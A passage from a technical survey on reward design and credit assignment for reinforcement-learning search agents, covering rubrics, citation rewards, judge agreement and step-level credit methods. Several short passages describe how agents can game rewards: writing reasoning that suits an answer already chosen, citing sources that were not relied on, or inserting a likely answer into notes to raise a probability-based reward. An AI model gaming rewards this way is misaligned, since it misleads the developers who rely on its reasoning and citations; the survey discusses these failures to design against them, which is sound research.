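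Searching first makes the criteria more specific. Only 22% of the criteria that a model wrote from memory stated a checkable fact, such as which benchmarks a report should mention, compared with 56% of those it wrote after a search. The effect on the reports was modest at first. Reinforcement learning for 500 steps raised the average over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 55.6 with rubrics from memory and to 56.7 with rubrics from a search. Nearly all of this gain came from one benchmark of scientific questions that also grades citations. A much longer run with more varied questions and evolving rubrics improved all four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points and brought the average to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Accuracy on short questions also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%, although this stage of training used only long ones.

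A separate reward checks citations. A language model splits the report into claims, and a judge gives each claim two scores:

- Recall measures support. A cited claim scores 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how fully the cited text supports it. An uncited claim scores 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does.
- Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it is not. An uncited claim gets 1.

The two combine into the claim's F1, and

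citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real retrieved text

Suppose a report has four claims: one fully supported, one partly supported by a relevant source, one missing a citation it needs, and one that needs none. Their F1 scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If all the citations are real, the reward is 0.8. A report can earn 0.4 even if none of its sources is relevant to its claims. It is also unclear whether this reward helped, because Shao and colleagues got comparable results when they split one training run in two and kept the citation reward in only one branch.

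*DEEPRUBRIC* first builds a tree of evidence and then derives both the question and its rubric from it, so the criteria match evidence that exists. In *RubricEM* (2026), the agent also uses rubrics to plan its research. For *ResearchRubrics*, which tests agents, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write every criterion, which took more than 2,800 hours for 101 tasks. One person drafted the task and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory. Some criteria cover things a user would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Even the best agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed such implicit points and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

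### How judges' scores compare with people's

Judges agree with people most often on narrow questions. In a manual review of ten rollouts, the judge in *Chaining the Evidence* was right 95.1% of the time about whether a statement had support. Broader criteria leave more room for disagreement, including among people. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three language models with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts about financial reports. The models agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time on average, and the analysts agreed with one another 81.1% of the time.

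The choice of scale matters too. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to each possible verdict, so a judge cannot do well by repeating the most common one. Judges scored 0.72–0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts, but about 0.55 when they could also give partial credit. Some of the drop is inevitable with three options, but *DRBench Pro* (2026) also chose yes-or-no scores after checking judges against 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts. Shao and colleagues' training reward uses partial credit, so it may be noisier than necessary.

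Agreement is lower for whole reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing pairs of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, but the test covered only ten pairs. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) had a judge and human experts rank three reports on each of 120 questions. The rankings matched exactly 61% of the time, compared with about 17% for random ordering. The researchers had already adjusted the judge's instructions to fit expert scores on the same questions, so agreement on new questions could be lower.

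Breaking a judgment into smaller parts does not always help. *DEER* (2025) found that splitting broad criteria into many detailed items lowered the judge's correlation with experts' ratings. The correlation was highest when the judge also received expert guidance on what to look for in each task. How researchers ask people to check a judge's scores matters too. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators called 97.5% of a judge's scores reasonable, but they had seen each score and its explanation first and might have given different scores on their own.

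### Does the written reasoning show how the agent reached its answer?

Most of these rewards depend on what the agent writes about its evidence, and that account may not match how it reached the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model relied on. A model can answer from memory and then cite a source that happens to agree. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Three search agents trained on correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

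An agent could therefore earn a faithfulness reward by writing notes that suit an answer it had already chosen. (Penalising what an agent writes in its reasoning carries a further risk, which the section on when step rewards are wrong or gamed discusses.)

One reply is that evidence that supports an answer is valuable even if it did not cause the answer. A reader can use a source to check a claim, even if the model would have made the same claim without it. Similarly, the second model in *R-Search* tests whether the evidence is enough for another reader to reach the right answer. This is a good defence of the rewards as a way to make answers checkable, but it does not show that the agent will follow evidence that contradicts its memory.

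The other approach is to measure reliance by changing the evidence and seeing how the agent's actions change. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) hides the retrieved text during training and rewards the agent according to how much this affects its actions. This avoids relying on the agent's own account, but an agent can also depend on irrelevant text. The paper warns that encouraging sensitivity to arbitrary retrieved text can make performance worse. Its method had the highest average F1 of the variants tested (0.456) and used irrelevant evidence the least.

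*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document at a time from an agent's search results and reran the rest of the attempt. It scored each document by whether removing it made the answer worse, made the next search less successful or added steps. Across 23,322 cases, these scores had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard measure of how useful the document was for answering the question. One possible reason is that removing either of two documents that contain the same fact may change nothing. Another is that a document may help only by suggesting the next query, as a passage about a perfume does by naming Britney Spears. A judge that rates each passage by its apparent usefulness, as in *Search-R2*, could miss both effects.

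## The case for inferring each step's credit from final results

On this view, a step is worth the difference it makes to the final result, and nobody has to define a good query or sufficient evidence. Take rollout B, which found Britney Spears's birthplace and then answered "Jackson, Mississippi". Suppose the agent would succeed in 30% of attempts continued from just before its second search, and in 70% of attempts continued from just after it. That search is worth +0.4, even though this particular attempt failed. The misreading that followed took the chance of success from 70% to zero, so it is worth −0.7. In general,

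credit of a step = expected final reward after the step − expected final reward before it

An advantage is supposed to estimate this quantity. If training could use the quantity directly, it wouldn't need a separate standard for judging steps, which could be wrong. But the quantity depends on expectations that nobody can observe, so researchers estimate them by running the agent again from the same point, comparing rollouts that pass through the same situation, tracking the probability the model gives to the right answer, or working backwards from known results.

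### Running the agent again from a step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, present a method called ReasonRAG. A program takes an unfinished rollout, has a model complete it k times, and computes

value of the step = average over the k continuations of (F1 of the answer × α^(number of steps))

The discount α, which is at most 1, gives more weight to correct answers reached in fewer steps. Suppose α is 0.9 and two of four continuations reach the right answer, one after 3 steps and the other after 5. The value is then (0.9³ + 0.9⁵)/4 = (0.729 + 0.590)/4 ≈ 0.33. Without the discount, it would be 0.5.

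ReasonRAG searches a tree of possible queries, extracted evidence and answers, returning most often to promising branches. It then pairs a better action with a worse one from the same point, which produced 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions. It uses these pairs to train a 7B agent to prefer the better action.

The ReasonRAG agent reached an average exact match of 34.4% on five benchmarks, against 32.8% for a *Search-R1* agent trained on 90,000 questions. The comparison favors ReasonRAG because the number of questions doesn't include the compute used for simulated continuations. GPT-4o also generated the training data, so the values measure how well GPT-4o could continue from a step, not how well the 7B agent could. But copying GPT-4o does not explain the whole result, since an agent trained only to imitate the preferred actions scored 23.9%, barely above the 22.0% it had before training.

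Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained the agent on outcomes alone. It scored 21.3% with the same 5,000 questions, slightly worse than with no training, but 32.0% with 10,000. The large jump suggests that the smaller run ended before the agent had learned much, so it is a weak baseline. ReasonRAG's lead over *Search-R1* also did not recur in *OASES*, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both methods under their own settings. ReasonRAG had an average F1 of 34.9%, and *Search-R1* had 42.1%.

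A few continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's value. If one step leads to success half the time and another 60% of the time, it takes about 200 continuations from each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Tree methods spread this computation across rollouts that share their early steps. The agent branches partway through, and the value of a branch is the average final reward of the rollouts below it. If two of three rollouts from one query succeed and all three from its sibling fail, the values are 0.67 and 0.

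Branching at every step is wasteful, since many steps hardly affect the result. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) expands the tree selectively, using a measure of how much each step improves the prospects of the right answer. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, choose branching points by a formula:

probability of branching ∝ √(predicted chance that the result changes / cost of the branch)

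In the experiments, the program branched at 52–58% of decisions on questions the agent sometimes answered correctly, but at 14–19% on questions it always or never answered correctly. Selective branching can bias the estimates, so the program gives more weight to results from points where a branch was unlikely. Removing these weights lowered exact match by 0.7 points.

*Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Samarinas, Chang and Zamani, 2026) introduces SLATE, in which the agent writes several versions of only the next step from a shared beginning, and a language model judges each version. The paper proves that for a rollout of T steps this can reduce the variance of the advantage by a factor of up to T. SLATE beat both outcome-only and step-reward baselines on seven benchmarks, with the largest gains on multi-hop questions and for small models.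 It saves computation, but its credit comes from the judge rather than from final results, which brings back the risk of rewarding the wrong thing.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid extra runs by looking for repeated situations in the rollouts they already have. They tested their method, GiGPO, on ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, and WebShop, a mock shopping site with over 1.1 million products. Several attempts at one shopping task will often reach the same page of search results. GiGPO collects every action taken from that page and compares how the attempts ended:

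return of an action = final reward × γ^(number of later steps)

step advantage = return − average return of all actions taken from the same state

total advantage = outcome advantage of the rollout + ω × step advantage

Feng and colleagues set ω to 1. They also tried dividing the step advantage by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

In an example based on theirs, one rollout opens the wrong item from the results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. With γ = 0.95, the step advantages are:

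| Action from the results page | Later steps | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | any number | 0 | −0.60 |

The right choice is correctly ranked above opening the wrong item, but only because of the discount. Opening the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from the mistake. A larger group with more successes would correct this.

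With a 7B model, GiGPO completed 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks, against 77.6% for GRPO, and 72.8% of WebShop tasks, against 66.1%. Without division by the standard deviation, the WebShop figure rose to 75.2%. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds out of roughly 363 per training iteration, which is about 0.15%. (The paper states less than 0.002%, apparently because it did not convert the fraction to a percentage.)

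GiGPO can assign credit to individual steps because states recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states did, partly because poorly trained agents go in circles. States repeat far less often for a search agent. If its state is the whole transcript, all rollouts start with the same question, but after the first step a single different word creates a new state. When no states repeat, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

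One remedy is to group states that are similar rather than identical, as *STAPO* (2026) does for free text. But a small difference in wording can matter a lot. A transcript about Kevin McCarthy the actor may look much like one about Kevin McCarthy the politician, yet call for a different next query.

Results for search agents are mixed. Surio and colleagues found that GiGPO raised average exact match from 37.4% to 39.3% for a 3B model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7B model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, grouped states that were at least 90% similar. Their 3B agent scored slightly lower than with GRPO (37.0% against 37.2%), but their 7B agent scored higher (41.1% against 37.8%).

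### Tracking the probability of the right answer

A program can also estimate a step's effect without finishing the rollout at all. IGPO, a training method first published in 2025, checks after every step how probable the agent's own model finds the gold answer. As *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it,

step reward = probability of the gold answer after the step − probability before it

At each turn, the program measures the probability the model assigns to the gold answer and adjusts it for the answer's length. This takes one extra pass through the model per turn but generates no new text. The last step receives the usual outcome reward.

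Suppose an agent makes three searches on the perfume question, and the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" goes from 0.05 to 0.30, 0.28 and 0.80.

| Search | Probability afterwards | Step reward | Change in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.05 | | |
| 1. Finds the passage naming Britney Spears | 0.30 | +0.25 | +1.79 |
| 2. Finds an unrelated perfume | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| 3. Finds her biography | 0.80 | +0.52 | +1.05 |
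| Total | | +0.75 | +2.77 |

The step rewards add up to the total change of 0.75, so, as with *PiCA*, padding a rollout with useless searches does not raise the total. (The section on combining step rewards with the final result covers the theorem on reward shaping behind this.)

Some methods, including *CIGPO* (2026), use the logarithm of the probability instead, which changes which search looks best. The biography search earns about twice as much as the search that identified the singer when rewards use plain probabilities, but less when they use logarithms. Neither ranking is obviously right, because the agent needed both searches. Logarithms make progress visible on hard questions, but they also magnify tiny changes. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 earns 2.3, more than any search in the table, although the agent would still almost never answer correctly.

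These methods have an advantage over rerunning when success is rare. If every continuation fails, all the values from rerunning are zero, but the probability of the gold answer can still rise or fall. *IG-Search* (2026) compares that probability with and without the retrieved documents and gives the credit to the query that found them. This provides a signal even from groups in which every rollout fails, and adds about 6.4% to training time.

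### Scoring the evidence without the agent's words

The probability depends on everything the model reads, including the agent's own reasoning. An agent could therefore raise it by writing a likely answer into its notes, even if the search found nothing. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a method they call evidence-based credit assignment. The scoring model sees only the question and the documents retrieved so far, without duplicates. If Φ(k) is the average log-probability per token of the gold answer after k searches, and the agent can make at most three searches, then

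credit of search k = (Φ(3) − Φ(k−1)) / 6

Each search gets credit for its own gain and for all later gains. This helps with multi-hop questions, where the first search may identify Britney Spears without making "McComb" any more likely. It then gets credit for the gain from the biography search it made possible.

The drawback is that a useless search can get credit for later success. With the logarithms in the table, the three searches earn 0.46, 0.16 and 0.17, so the search for an unrelated perfume gets almost as much as the one that found the biography. Wang and colleagues remove positive credit from a search that returns no new documents, but the perfume search keeps its credit because the irrelevant document it returned was new.

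The program next compares each rollout's credit with that of the half of the group that does not contain it. If that half included the rollout, a lone success would get the same advantage whatever the size of its gain. A version that compared each rollout with the whole group scored 2.0 points lower. The comparison with the other half changes the advantage of a search by at most 0.2, and the final answer keeps its ordinary outcome advantage.

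| Agent | Average exact match, 3B | Average exact match, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | 37.0 | 41.1 |
| Evidence-based credit | 38.2 | 42.6 |

The 4.8-point gain for the 7B model is probably inflated by a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues' outcome-only 7B agent scored barely higher than their 3B one, whereas Surio and colleagues' outcome-only 7B agent reached 42.0% on the same seven benchmarks. The two teams used different amounts of training data, though, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

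The method gave a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every 3B rollout failed. A signal isn't necessarily useful, since a variant that credited only the words of the query, and not the reasoning that led to it, had one in 98.0% of such groups and scored 35.3%, below GRPO. The 3B agent also made duplicate queries in fewer rollouts, 25% instead of 42%. But it didn't learn when to stop searching, and like the GRPO agent, it made all three permitted searches on practically every question.

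Results for TIPS, another recent method based on the probability of the gold answer, vary between teams. Its published averages are 33.6% for a 3B model and 41.7% for a 7B model, above the 32.5% and 38.5% that Wang and colleagues quote for *Search-R1*. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, TIPS scored lower than *Search-R1*, with an average F1 of 38.8% against 42.1%.

### Having the agent answer after every search

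A model may give the gold answer a high probability and still write something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore have it write an interim answer at the start and after every search, and score each one like a final answer. Their method, OASES, uses

step reward = 0.5 × (score of the interim answer after the search − score of the one before it)

The agent writes these interim answers itself, and training rewards it for getting them right. The stated reason is that an agent trained only to search may become worse at judging what it has found. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses the same kind of difference, but with separate models for searching and answering.

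Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 7B agent reached an average F1 of 50.0% on five benchmarks, against 45.9% for the best earlier method they tested. Their ablation, also measured in F1, gives a better idea of where the improvement came from.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Step rewards, interim answers by the agent but without training on them | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
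| Step rewards, interim answers by a fixed GPT-4o | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |
| Training on interim answers, no step rewards | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| Both | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

Much of OASES's lead over earlier methods does not come from credit assignment. When rewarded only for final answers, its agent already scored 58.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 51.2% for *Search-R1*. Adding step rewards from an evaluator that was not trained alongside the agent lowered the score on all three benchmarks when the agent wrote the interim answers, and on two of the three when GPT-4o wrote them. Tying a reward to the final result is evidently not enough if the model that estimates the result interprets the evidence differently from the agent.

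### Working backwards with hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment starts from a finished rollout and considers how strongly each action is associated with the result. For right-or-wrong results, Bayes' rule gives

chance of success after the action / chance of success before it = share of successful attempts with the action / share of all attempts with the action

Suppose an agent makes many attempts from the same situation and writes a certain query in 20% of them, but in 40% of the successful ones. The query then doubles the chance of success. If that chance was 30%, it becomes 60%, and the query's credit is the difference, +0.3.

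In open text, the agent rarely writes exactly the same thing twice, so a program cannot count how often each action preceded a given result. The original 2019 version of the method trains a second model to estimate how likely each action was given the result. HCAPO, introduced in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), uses the agent's own language model instead. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), HCAPO runs the model once more with the result in view and uses its probabilities as the estimate. This needs no further rollouts. But a small model may reason too poorly to give precise credit, and text that reveals the result differs from anything the agent sees when it acts.

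### Twin rollouts

Running the agent again from a step changes two things: the step, and the luck of everything that follows. The second attempt may fail because the new query was worse, or because the agent happened to misread a passage that it usually reads correctly. Surio and colleagues remove much of this luck. A language model chooses each token using random numbers, and a program can save those numbers. Their method, TWICE, replaces one decision with an alternative and then reuses the original random numbers for all later turns. The credit is

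credit of the decision = final reward of the rollout − final reward of its twin

If the alternative makes little difference, the twin usually continues in much the same way and ends with the same result, so the credit is 0. With fresh random numbers, the results might differ by chance. Using the same random numbers for both twins does not bias the estimate, and it reduces the variance to 1 − ρ times what it would be with fresh ones, where ρ measures how closely the twins' results agree. For a 3B model, ρ averaged 0.57.

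To check the credit itself, Surio and colleagues took 1,036 decisions and estimated the true worth of each from 128 further rollouts. Ordinary GRPO gave the wrong sign to 31.8% of the decisions that mattered, discouraging helpful ones or encouraging harmful ones. The error rate was 24.9% with comparisons between branches of a tree, 21.7% with one alternative and fresh random numbers, 18.6% with repeated continuations before and after each step, and 6.9% with twins.

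A twin alone still cannot give the good search in rollout B positive credit. B's final reward is 0, so the difference is 0 if the twin also fails and −1 if the twin succeeds. The search gets proper credit only on average, through other rollouts in which the agent makes the same search and then reads the passage correctly. ReasonRAG can give B's search a high value straight away because it continues the rollout several times from just after that search.

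TWICE also needs tools that return the same result when the agent repeats a request, so on the live web the program has to store every response. (There is more on exact replay in the section on when step rewards are wrong or gamed.) When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, ρ fell to 0.36, though TWICE still scored 1.7 points higher than the equivalent method with fresh random numbers.

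### Learning step rewards from ranked rollouts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, need neither a gold answer nor repeated attempts from one point. Their method, iStar, only needs to know which of two complete rollouts was better. It trains a second language model to give the actions in better rollouts more probability, and the actions in worse ones less. Then

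step reward = β × log(probability of the action under the second model / probability under the agent)

With β set to 0.05, an action's reward is β × 0.69 if the second model assigns it twice the probability that the agent does, and −β × 0.69 if the second model assigns it half. The program compares these rewards across all the steps in a group and adds the resulting step advantage to the outcome advantage.

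On WebShop, a 7B agent succeeded in 86.5% of tasks with iStar, 84.1% with GiGPO and 77.4% with iStar's underlying algorithm and outcome rewards alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, a set of social conversations in which a language model scores how well the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. GiGPO doesn't apply there because two conversations rarely reach the same state. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%.

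The rankings determine which rollout should have the larger total, but not how to divide that total among its steps. The second model must infer the division from which actions tend to appear in good rollouts and which in bad ones. With too few rollouts, it will also credit a needless third search that happens to occur in the successful ones. Zhang still considers iStar suited to tasks where every other method is too expensive, and describes a related method, StepAgent, that infers step rewards from expert demonstrations.

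### What the methods cost

Surio and colleagues compared several of these methods using the same data, search engine and number of updates. VinePPO estimates the chance of success before and after each step by running two continuations from each point. CRR runs one alternative with fresh random numbers. Tree-GRPO and AT²PO are tree methods. The scores are average exact-match percentages across the seven benchmarks.

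| Method | 3B | 7B | Generated text, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice the rollouts | 38.1 | 42.7 | 2.0 |
| IGPO | 38.7 | 43.1 | 1.0 |
| GiGPO | 39.3 | 43.6 | 1.0 |
| Tree-GRPO | 40.5 | 44.4 | 1.0 |
| AT²PO | 41.0 | 44.8 | 1.0 |
| CRR | 40.3 | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8 | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

More computation does not explain the gains, because doubling the number of ordinary rollouts added only 0.7 points. The computation required is a serious objection to VinePPO, which generated more than three times as much text and did no better than AT²PO. It is a much weaker objection to the tree methods, GiGPO and IGPO. However, these results come from the team that developed TWICE, and the agents could make at most four searches. On tasks with dozens of steps, each continuation is longer and there are more points to continue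 from, so rerunning takes far more computation.

### Gold answers and the agent's own habits

Methods that track the probability of the gold answer need its exact wording, so they can't be used for research reports. Even a short answer may have several acceptable forms, and Wang and colleagues score only the shortest. The other methods need only a score or a ranking for the finished rollout, which a judge can provide if a program can't.

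A gold answer also guards against false claims that could distort Sun and colleagues' reliability score. A page with such a claim should make the gold answer less probable, so the search that found the page would lose credit.

A deeper objection is that all this credit depends on what the current model tends to do next. If an agent misreads biographies nine times out of ten, a search that finds the right biography will earn little credit, although the fault lies in the reading. If the model already answers a question correctly from memory 90% of the time, the best search can add only 0.1 to its success rate, and a useless one may appear to lead to success. When labels from repeated attempts produced a worse agent than GPT-4o's judgments did, Xiong and colleagues blamed such answers from memory.

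Defenders can reply that a step's credit should depend on what the agent can do now, because training aims to improve the agent as it is. A better search will not help an agent that cannot use the results. Once the agent learns to read biographies, the same search will earn more credit. This reply holds only if the program keeps updating its estimates as the agent learns. ReasonRAG takes its values from a different model and fixes them before training begins, whereas OASES keeps training the evaluator together with the agent.

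The reply also rests on the assumption that only final accuracy matters. If the developer wants answers that a reader can check, an agent that could answer from memory should still search, even when searching barely changes its chance of being right. Credit inferred from final results will give that search little value unless the final reward favors answers grounded in sources over answers from memory.

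## How rewards for different decisions come into conflict

When an agent must give correct answers, cite evidence for them and avoid wasted searches, a step can serve one aim at the expense of another. Rewards for search agents can conflict in three ways. The outcome reward can penalize a good step or reward a bad one. Two rewards for individual steps can give the same text conflicting scores. And a step that looks useless when the agent takes it can prove useful later.

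### Good steps with bad results, and the reverse

Liu, Chen and colleagues sort rollouts into four types by whether any retrieved passage contained the gold answer and whether the final answer was right.

| Type | Evidence found | Answer | Steps that get the wrong sign from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | right | searches made after finding the evidence |
| B | yes | wrong | searches that led to the evidence |
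| C | no | wrong | none |
| D | no | right | the failed searches, if any, and the unsupported answer |

Type B includes both the agent that misread the passages on cue balls and the one that ran out of turns while looking for the castle. In the example of type C, the question is who wrote the screenplay for *Abandoned*, a television series. The agent retrieved an article on a Bosnian film with a similar title and named that film's writer, so a negative advantage suits both the search and the answer.

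Type C also includes an agent that identifies Britney Spears but never finds her birthplace, because the retrieved text lacks the gold answer. The classification does not reflect that the agent's first search was good. *ABSeeker* (2026) points out that failed rollouts can contain sound verification and useful elimination of candidates, and that successful ones can contain steps that discard good evidence.

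Training can punish correct early steps for a late mistake, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call "gradient conflict". To measure how common this is, Liu, Chen and colleagues took a 3B agent at four points in its *Search-R1* training and ran it five times on each of 100 questions per benchmark. They counted the tokens in all searches up to and including the one that first returned the gold answer. Between 38% and 51% of these tokens were in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer or none. The share was highest before training and lowest at the last checkpoint, as expected if the agent was learning to use its evidence. But the count includes failed searches before the successful one, so not all of these tokens deserved credit.

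Misplaced credit grew over the same period. Among tokens in rollouts with correct answers, the share in needless later searches or in rollouts without evidence rose from 33% to 40%.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured the problem another way. They counted a search step as probably good if every document it retrieved also turned up in a correct rollout of the same question. With a 7B model, 43.97% of the intermediate steps that received a negative advantage met this test, and early steps met it more often than late ones. The researchers themselves reviewed 100 steps that passed and judged 89 helpful. Among steps that shared no documents with a correct rollout, a language model judged 17% helpful, so the test also misses some good steps.

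It is less clear how much damage this does. Wu, Xie and colleagues reached an average F1 of 56.7% with a method that weakens the penalty on good steps, but halving the penalty on every intermediate step gave 55.1%. The harm may therefore come more from the amount of negative advantage than from which steps receive it. They also found a conflict over text that involves no decision. The marker that opens each block of reasoning is the same in every rollout, yet its advantage is positive in some and negative in others. Leaving the marker out of the update raised F1 from 49.2% to 52.6%.

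### When finding evidence earns no net credit

Defenders of outcome rewards accept that individual searches get credit with the wrong sign, but argue that good searches still receive more credit than bad ones on average. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove an identity that shows when this is true within a group. Suppose a share p of the group's n rollouts found the evidence. These rollouts have accuracy a₁, and the others have accuracy a₀. Each rollout receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation s.

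1. Each advantage is (reward − m)/s. The np rollouts that found the evidence have an average reward of a₁, so their advantages add up to np(a₁ − m)/s.
2. The mean is m = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀, so a₁ − m = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀).
3. Substituting this into the first line gives

summed advantage of the rollouts that found the evidence = n·p·(1 − p)·(a₁ − a₀) / s

The difference a₁ − a₀ is the grounding gap. All the other factors are positive, so finding evidence earns positive net credit only if rollouts with evidence are more accurate than rollouts without it. In the Curious group, one of the two rollouts with evidence is right (A), and one of the two without it is also right (D). So the gap is zero, and A's +1 cancels B's −1.

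Guesses from memory change the credit, as in this example with a group of five rollouts. Three rollouts find the evidence, and two of those three answer correctly. The other two rollouts find no evidence.

| Right answers among the two without evidence | Grounding gap | Summed advantage of the three with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.67 | +1.63 |
| 1 | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The three rollouts with evidence are the same in every row, but lucky guesses by other rollouts in the group are enough to make their total credit negative.

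This is the correct result for a developer who wants only right answers. But the identity separates two problems that look alike. The blame on B's searches is partly noise, which more rollouts will reduce as long as the agent usually reads its evidence correctly. The credit for D is not noise, because D is as good as A when judged only on accuracy, so extra rollouts will never teach the agent to prefer A.

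The identity only adds up one number per rollout, while the actual update also depends on the text of each rollout and on how strongly a change to one piece of text affects others.

### Accuracy without grounding

Training on the outcome can raise an agent's accuracy while making it less likely to retrieve evidence for its answers. Before training, Liu, Chen and colleagues' 3B model answered 25 of the 125 Bamboogle questions correctly, and had retrieved the gold answer for 21 of them (84.0%). After *Search-R1* training, it answered 35 correctly, but had retrieved the gold answer for only 15 of them (42.9%). These counts use a lenient standard that accepts any answer containing the gold answer. Across all 125 questions, the number for which the model retrieved the gold answer fell from 44 to 24.

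On MuSiQue, the share of right answers with evidence fell from 88.3% to 71.8% because unsupported right answers rose from about 1.2% of questions to 3.9%. The agent still gave slightly more supported right answers than before, up from 9.1% of questions to 9.9%.

Outcome rewards do not generally have this effect. The share rose on the other five benchmarks, and the average over all seven rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. With a 30B model, the share rose on every benchmark, including Bamboogle, where it went from 86.2% to 93.2%. The measure is imperfect because a passage can contain the gold answer without supporting it, and a "yes" or "no" answer rarely appears in the text.

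It is also uncertain whether the vanishing grounding gap caused the loss. The agent became better at finding evidence on its training sets, NQ and HotpotQA, and Type D rollouts were rare in training. The loss appeared on benchmarks the agent had not trained on, whereas the identity applies to the groups it did train on. Still, when Liu, Chen and colleagues corrected the credit for searches and answers separately (see the section on combining step rewards with the final result), the Bamboogle share rose to 96.0%, which suggests that credit assignment was at least part of the cause.

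These results are compatible with *SAAS*, in which outcome rewards led to too much searching and, by training step 50, the agent almost never answered without a search. An agent that searches every time can still produce type D rollouts, because they include those in which it searches, finds nothing and then answers from memory.

### Finding evidence against saving searches

Step rewards can conflict even when each is reasonable. For example, a developer might give the four Curious rollouts a reward of 1 for finding the evidence and an economy reward of 1 − (searches / 4), where 4 is the number of searches allowed. This example leaves out the outcome reward for now.

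The program can add the rewards before or after normalising them. Ordinary GRPO adds them first, then normalises the totals with the group's mean and standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately, then adds the results. (It also rescales the totals across the training batch, which does not change the ranking here.) *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the second approach to train a search agent.

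| Rollout | Searches | Evidence reward | Economy reward | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.90 | +0.04 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.90 | +0.04 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.51 | −0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

D, which never searched, is below average under the first rule and best under the second.

This happens because the rewards vary by different amounts. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the evidence reward and about 0.32 for the economy reward, so normalising them separately multiplies differences in evidence by 2 and differences in economy by about 3.1. A's lead over D in evidence grows from 1 to 2, while D's lead in economy grows from 0.75 to 2.3. This has the same effect as giving economy a weight of about 1.5, which the developer never chose.

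The implied weight also changes from group to group. If B had missed the evidence, A and D would tie at +0.77 under the second rule, even though neither had changed.

Adding the rewards first avoids this but has faults of its own. C's total is only 0.31 below the mean, yet it receives the largest advantage in the table. The two rewards pull in opposite directions, so their totals vary less than either reward does:

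variance of the totals = 0.25 + 0.11 − 0.31 ≈ 0.04

The negative term, which is twice the covariance of the two rewards, reduces the standard deviation of the totals to 0.21. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every difference. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a source of unstable training.

Adding rewards before computing advantages also discards information. In an example from *GDPO*, three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so the agent learns nothing from the group. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, rollouts with equal totals get equal advantages, even if they earned those totals differently.

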